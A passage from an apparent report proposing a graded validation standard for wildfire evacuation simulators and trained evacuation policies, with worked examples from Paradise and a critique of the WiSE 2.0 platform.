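Here N is the number of runs, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the 90 percent time over ten trial runs, and Z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. E is the acceptable error in the average, which is 5 minutes for evacuations of under three hours and 10 minutes for longer ones. If the invented town's 90 percent time has a standard deviation of 12 minutes, N is 5.5, so six runs are enough to keep the average stable to within 10 minutes. But the formula accounts only for random variation between runs. If the exit really carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and the simulator assumes 1,500, the simulated 90 percent time is 81 minutes too short in every run.

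Other rules in the guidance would need to change for a wildfire. The NRC suggests that models extend at least a mile beyond the evacuated area, and about a mile more where a major route meets a sudden loss of capacity or a large city. But Clark Road's five-mile queue began at a stop sign six miles outside Paradise. For fog, the NRC suggests cutting speeds by 15 percent, while drivers in the Lund experiment slowed by 28 percent in the thinnest smoke.

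ISO 20414, published in 2020, is the international standard for testing building evacuation models. Ronchi and colleagues used its format for their code tests for wildfire evacuation models. Code clearly passes or fails such tests, but it is much harder to say how closely a model should match a real evacuation. They left that question open in their 2013 note for NIST. They noted that reconstructing a past fire and predicting how long occupants need to escape may require different criteria. They also asked whether developers, users or a third party should do the testing.

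Two frameworks from other fields start from the decision instead. One is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. A team first writes down the question the model will help answer. It then rates how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. V&V 40 sets no universal pass mark, and requires more thorough testing when the combined risk is higher.

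NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Modelers score their work from 0 to 4 on factors such as verification, validation and the quality of the input data, and report the scores to the decision maker. Each project decides how high the scores need to be.

Both frameworks can be applied to an event that has happened only once, because neither derives its limits from data from repeated days. On ASME's scales, a simulator that helps fire officers choose between two printed plans carries moderate risk, because the officers can overrule it. The same simulator carries the highest risk if a policy trained in it issues orders by itself. Neither framework provides a list of tests for a wildfire simulator.

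### A graded standard

The standard in this table is this report's proposal, and no agency has adopted it. Each column includes the previous column's requirements and adds more.

| Requirement | Comparing fixed plans | Advising on an optimized plan | Acting live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified code | Passes tests of roads, junctions, spillback and closures | Chosen plan gains nothing from teleporting or similar workarounds | Also passes with late, wrong and missing data |
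| Blind hindcast | One evacuation | Two, including one with road closures | Three or more, using only data that officials had at the time |
| Errors | Reported by zone and hour | Reported by road and quarter-hour | Updated after every evacuation |
| Ranking | Holds in every model that fits the records | Also holds in a second simulator | Holds for the policy's whole range of actions |
| Predicted gain | Larger than the error in comparing the plans | Also larger than luck would produce in a search of that size | The same, with realistic delays |
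| Worst credible case | Reported for both plans | No worse than under the existing plan | The same, including failure of the policy's own data |
| Trial | None needed | Drill or road test of each new measure | Runs alongside officials' decisions in real fires |
| Fallback | Existing plan stays in force until officials replace it | Written rule for abandoning the new plan | Automatic, with an official able to trigger it |

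In a blind hindcast, the modelers hand over a finished program before they see the traffic record. A second group supplies the inputs, such as the evacuation orders and the fire's path, and scores the output. Modelers can no longer do this properly with the main Paradise record because it is public. Agencies could make blind hindcasts routine for future fires by holding back the traffic data until modelers have submitted their programs. One hindcast should include road closures because a simulator that handles an open network well may still send drivers down a road that the fire is about to cut.

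A model's error for a zone matters when it is larger than the plan's safety margin. In the hypothetical holiday weekend, the error for the nearest zone was 72 minutes, and the margin before the fire arrived was only 30 minutes. The model therefore fails for that zone, even though its clearance time for the whole town was exactly right.

The contraflow plan in the two-road town would have failed the ranking requirement, because it is slower than the ordinary plan under some merge capacities that fit the record. A plan that reverses one road and opens the other to evacuees would pass.

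The more plans an optimizer tries, and the less of the simulator's error those plans share, the larger a gain must be before planners can trust it. For the best of 1,000 equally good plans, the false saving was more than an hour and a half when the errors were independent but only about half an hour when they were mostly shared. Planners can roughly estimate how much error is shared by running the same plans in several models that fit the records. If the plans' times all rise or fall together from one model to the next, much of the error is probably shared.

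Fire officers should list the worst credible cases before anyone sees the results. The list might include the loss of each exit in turn, an evacuation order issued half an hour late, and a power cut. Comparing the policy with the existing plan in each case avoids a weakness of worst-case optimization, which can't choose between plans if they all fail in the worst fire on the list.

The trained policy that sent a quarter of the invented town's traffic down a canyon road would fail this requirement, even though it saved an hour and a half in simulation. The road carries 500 vehicles an hour, and a fire that reached the canyon after two hours would catch 500 cars, while the existing plan sends none that way.

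The policy could pass if it stopped using the canyon early enough for the queue to drain. Ignoring driving time, it would have to stop after 1 hour 20 minutes, or after 57 minutes to allow for a fire 40 percent faster than forecast. With the 57-minute limit, about 700 vehicles would take the canyon road and the town would clear in roughly 5 hours 30 minutes. This keeps only a third of the predicted time saving, but that third is much more likely to be real.

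In a trial alongside officials, the policy receives live data and records what it would do, but people make the decisions. Reviewers can't tell whether its plan would have worked, because nobody follows it. They can check whether its data arrived in time and whether it gave an impossible instruction, such as sending cars toward a road that police had closed. In Paradise, where officials worked from two different lists of evacuated zones, a trial would have shown which list the policy was using.

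A live policy also needs a measurable sign that conditions have left the range it was trained for. The simulated exit passes 375 vehicles every 15 minutes. Evacuations have cut freeway capacity by up to 14 percent, which would lower the count to about 320. A count below 300 suggests another cause, perhaps a crash, and the town should return to its printed plan until someone finds out what happened. Detectors miss some vehicles in stop-and-go traffic, so there will be false alarms.

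The printed plan also has to work from whatever situation the policy leaves when it stops. Officials can replace staged orders with a general order at any moment, but they can't easily return a reversed lane to inbound traffic while it is full of outbound cars. A live policy should therefore not reverse a lane unless the printed plan can continue with it reversed.

### Grading WiSE 2.0

WiSE 2.0, the platform from the University of California, Los Angeles, is a useful test case because Chalgham and colleagues intend it for evacuation planning. Their example of closing Honey Run Road near Paradise compares two fixed plans, so only the first column applies.

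The platform closes roads as the simulated fire reaches them and reroutes traffic around the closures, which many simulators don't do. It also records each vehicle's departure time and travel time, and whether the fire caught up with it. Chalgham and colleagues could therefore report errors by zone and hour with little extra work.

But they published only one figure for the whole town, a 16 percent chance of safe evacuation. Since they also calibrated the platform on the Camp Fire, the figure's match with the responders' estimate counts as calibration under the UK rule. They report no tests of the code. The platform closes roads using hourly fire perimeters, which are coarse for a town where the median zone had less than half an hour between the evacuation order and the first fire.

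Chalgham and colleagues give no range for the 1.5-point gain from closing Honey Run Road. The gain might hold even if the 16 percent figure is wrong, since many errors affect the result both with and without the closure. But the platform sends each driver along the shortest path, weighted by road type and number of lanes, and reroutes drivers only around closures. The gain comes from moving drivers to Skyway, so it depends directly on this routing assumption, and in Paradise police sent many drivers along other routes.

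The worst case, in which the plan closes Honey Run Road and fire closes Skyway, is also missing. In the real fire, part of Skyway was closed for about six hours. Both closures together would have left the western side of town with one fewer way out, and the 1.5-point gain could have become a loss.

On the published evidence, WiSE 2.0 doesn't meet the requirements for comparing fixed plans. Chalgham and colleagues also propose it for tabletop exercises, in which responders rehearse an evacuation under several versions of a fire. These exercises need plausible fires more than accurate percentages, and the platform already suits them. Chalgham and colleagues plan further validation studies. A good one would be a blind prediction of the hourly traffic at Fort McMurray in 2024, if the counts are available and the researchers haven't seen them.

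### Too few events

The scarcity of wildfire evacuations is only a partial obstacle to meeting a standard like this for the first two columns. A single well-recorded evacuation provides hundreds of checks on a traffic model, such as when each street jammed and cleared. But it provides only one test of how people respond to a warning, because everyone in it faced the same fire and the same orders. Drills, merge counts and hurricane evacuations can test some of the rest.

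The objection is correct for live use. A policy that makes a serious mistake in 14 percent of evacuations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none while running alongside officials in 20 evacuations. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 evacuations without a serious mistake. The Canadian count of 547 evacuations in 28 years averages about 20 a year, so a nationwide trial would take about 15 years, and most of the evacuations would be small.

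The missing evidence would still matter under a lower validation standard. A town could begin by giving the policy limited control that is easy to revoke, such as timing the signals at one junction where a police officer can step in. This would build a record of the policy's performance without putting the whole evacuation at risk.

### The cost of waiting

Testing a policy takes time, and people may die in fires that a better policy would have helped them escape. Whether to wait for the results depends on how likely the policy is to be better and how long the tests take.

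Let p be the probability that the new policy is better than the existing plan. If it is better, it saves g lives per evacuation, and if it is worse, it costs l lives. The town would use it for H years, and testing would take T of those years. Suppose for simplicity that the tests always give the right answer, and that nobody would notice a bad policy without them. Adopting it untested then costs H(1 − p)l in expected lives, multiplied by the number of evacuations per year. Waiting costs T·p·g, multiplied by the same number. Testing first saves more lives if

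H(1 − p)l > T·p·g

If the policy has an 80 percent chance of being better, the possible gain and loss are equal, and the town would use it for 20 years, then testing is worthwhile if it takes less than five years. With a 95 percent chance, the limit is about one year. With the same 95 percent chance, if a bad policy would cause five times as many deaths as a good one would prevent, the limit rises to about five years. A policy that traps a queue on a burning road could easily be that harmful.

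Real tests are sometimes wrong, which weakens the case for waiting. The assumption that nobody would notice a bad policy is more realistic than it looks, because a town may evacuate only once in 20 years and discover the fault only during that evacuation.

The value of p matters most, and a good training score is weak evidence that p is high. In the traffic signal experiments, the learned policies outperformed the fixed-time plan, but a 20-second delay was enough to make them perform worse than it on every network.

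Some of the waiting is avoidable. Running a simulation of Paradise 100 times, at up to an hour each, takes about four days on one computer. Collecting records and organizing drills takes far longer, but agencies can do both while modelers are still building the simulator. While the tests go on, towns can also take many measures that don't depend on a trained policy, such as installing sirens, which Paradise lacked, and giving all officials the same list of evacuated zones.

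In some emergencies, waiting to validate a simulator makes no sense. If a fire is an hour away and officials have no plan, an untested simulator may be better than a guess, provided they know it is untested and trust what they can see over its output.

### Existing plans

Most existing evacuation plans were never validated either. Paradise's plan assumed that only a few zones would leave at once, and it failed when the whole town had to evacuate. It seems unfair to require blind hindcasts of a new policy when the plan it would replace has never passed one.

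The comparison in the standard partly addresses this, because planners have to run the existing plan through the same models and the same bad cases. There is still reason to require more of the optimized plan. Handwritten plans have mistakes too, but an optimizer can try thousands of versions and keep the one that benefits most from a simulator's errors. Residents may also know the existing plan, and some have practiced it.

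If the existing plan is plainly bad, for example because it leaves thousands of people in a queue whenever more than three zones evacuate, a new policy could be no worse and still be dangerous. In that case, planners should also compare the new policy with the simplest alternative, such as one early order for the whole town with police at the main junctions.
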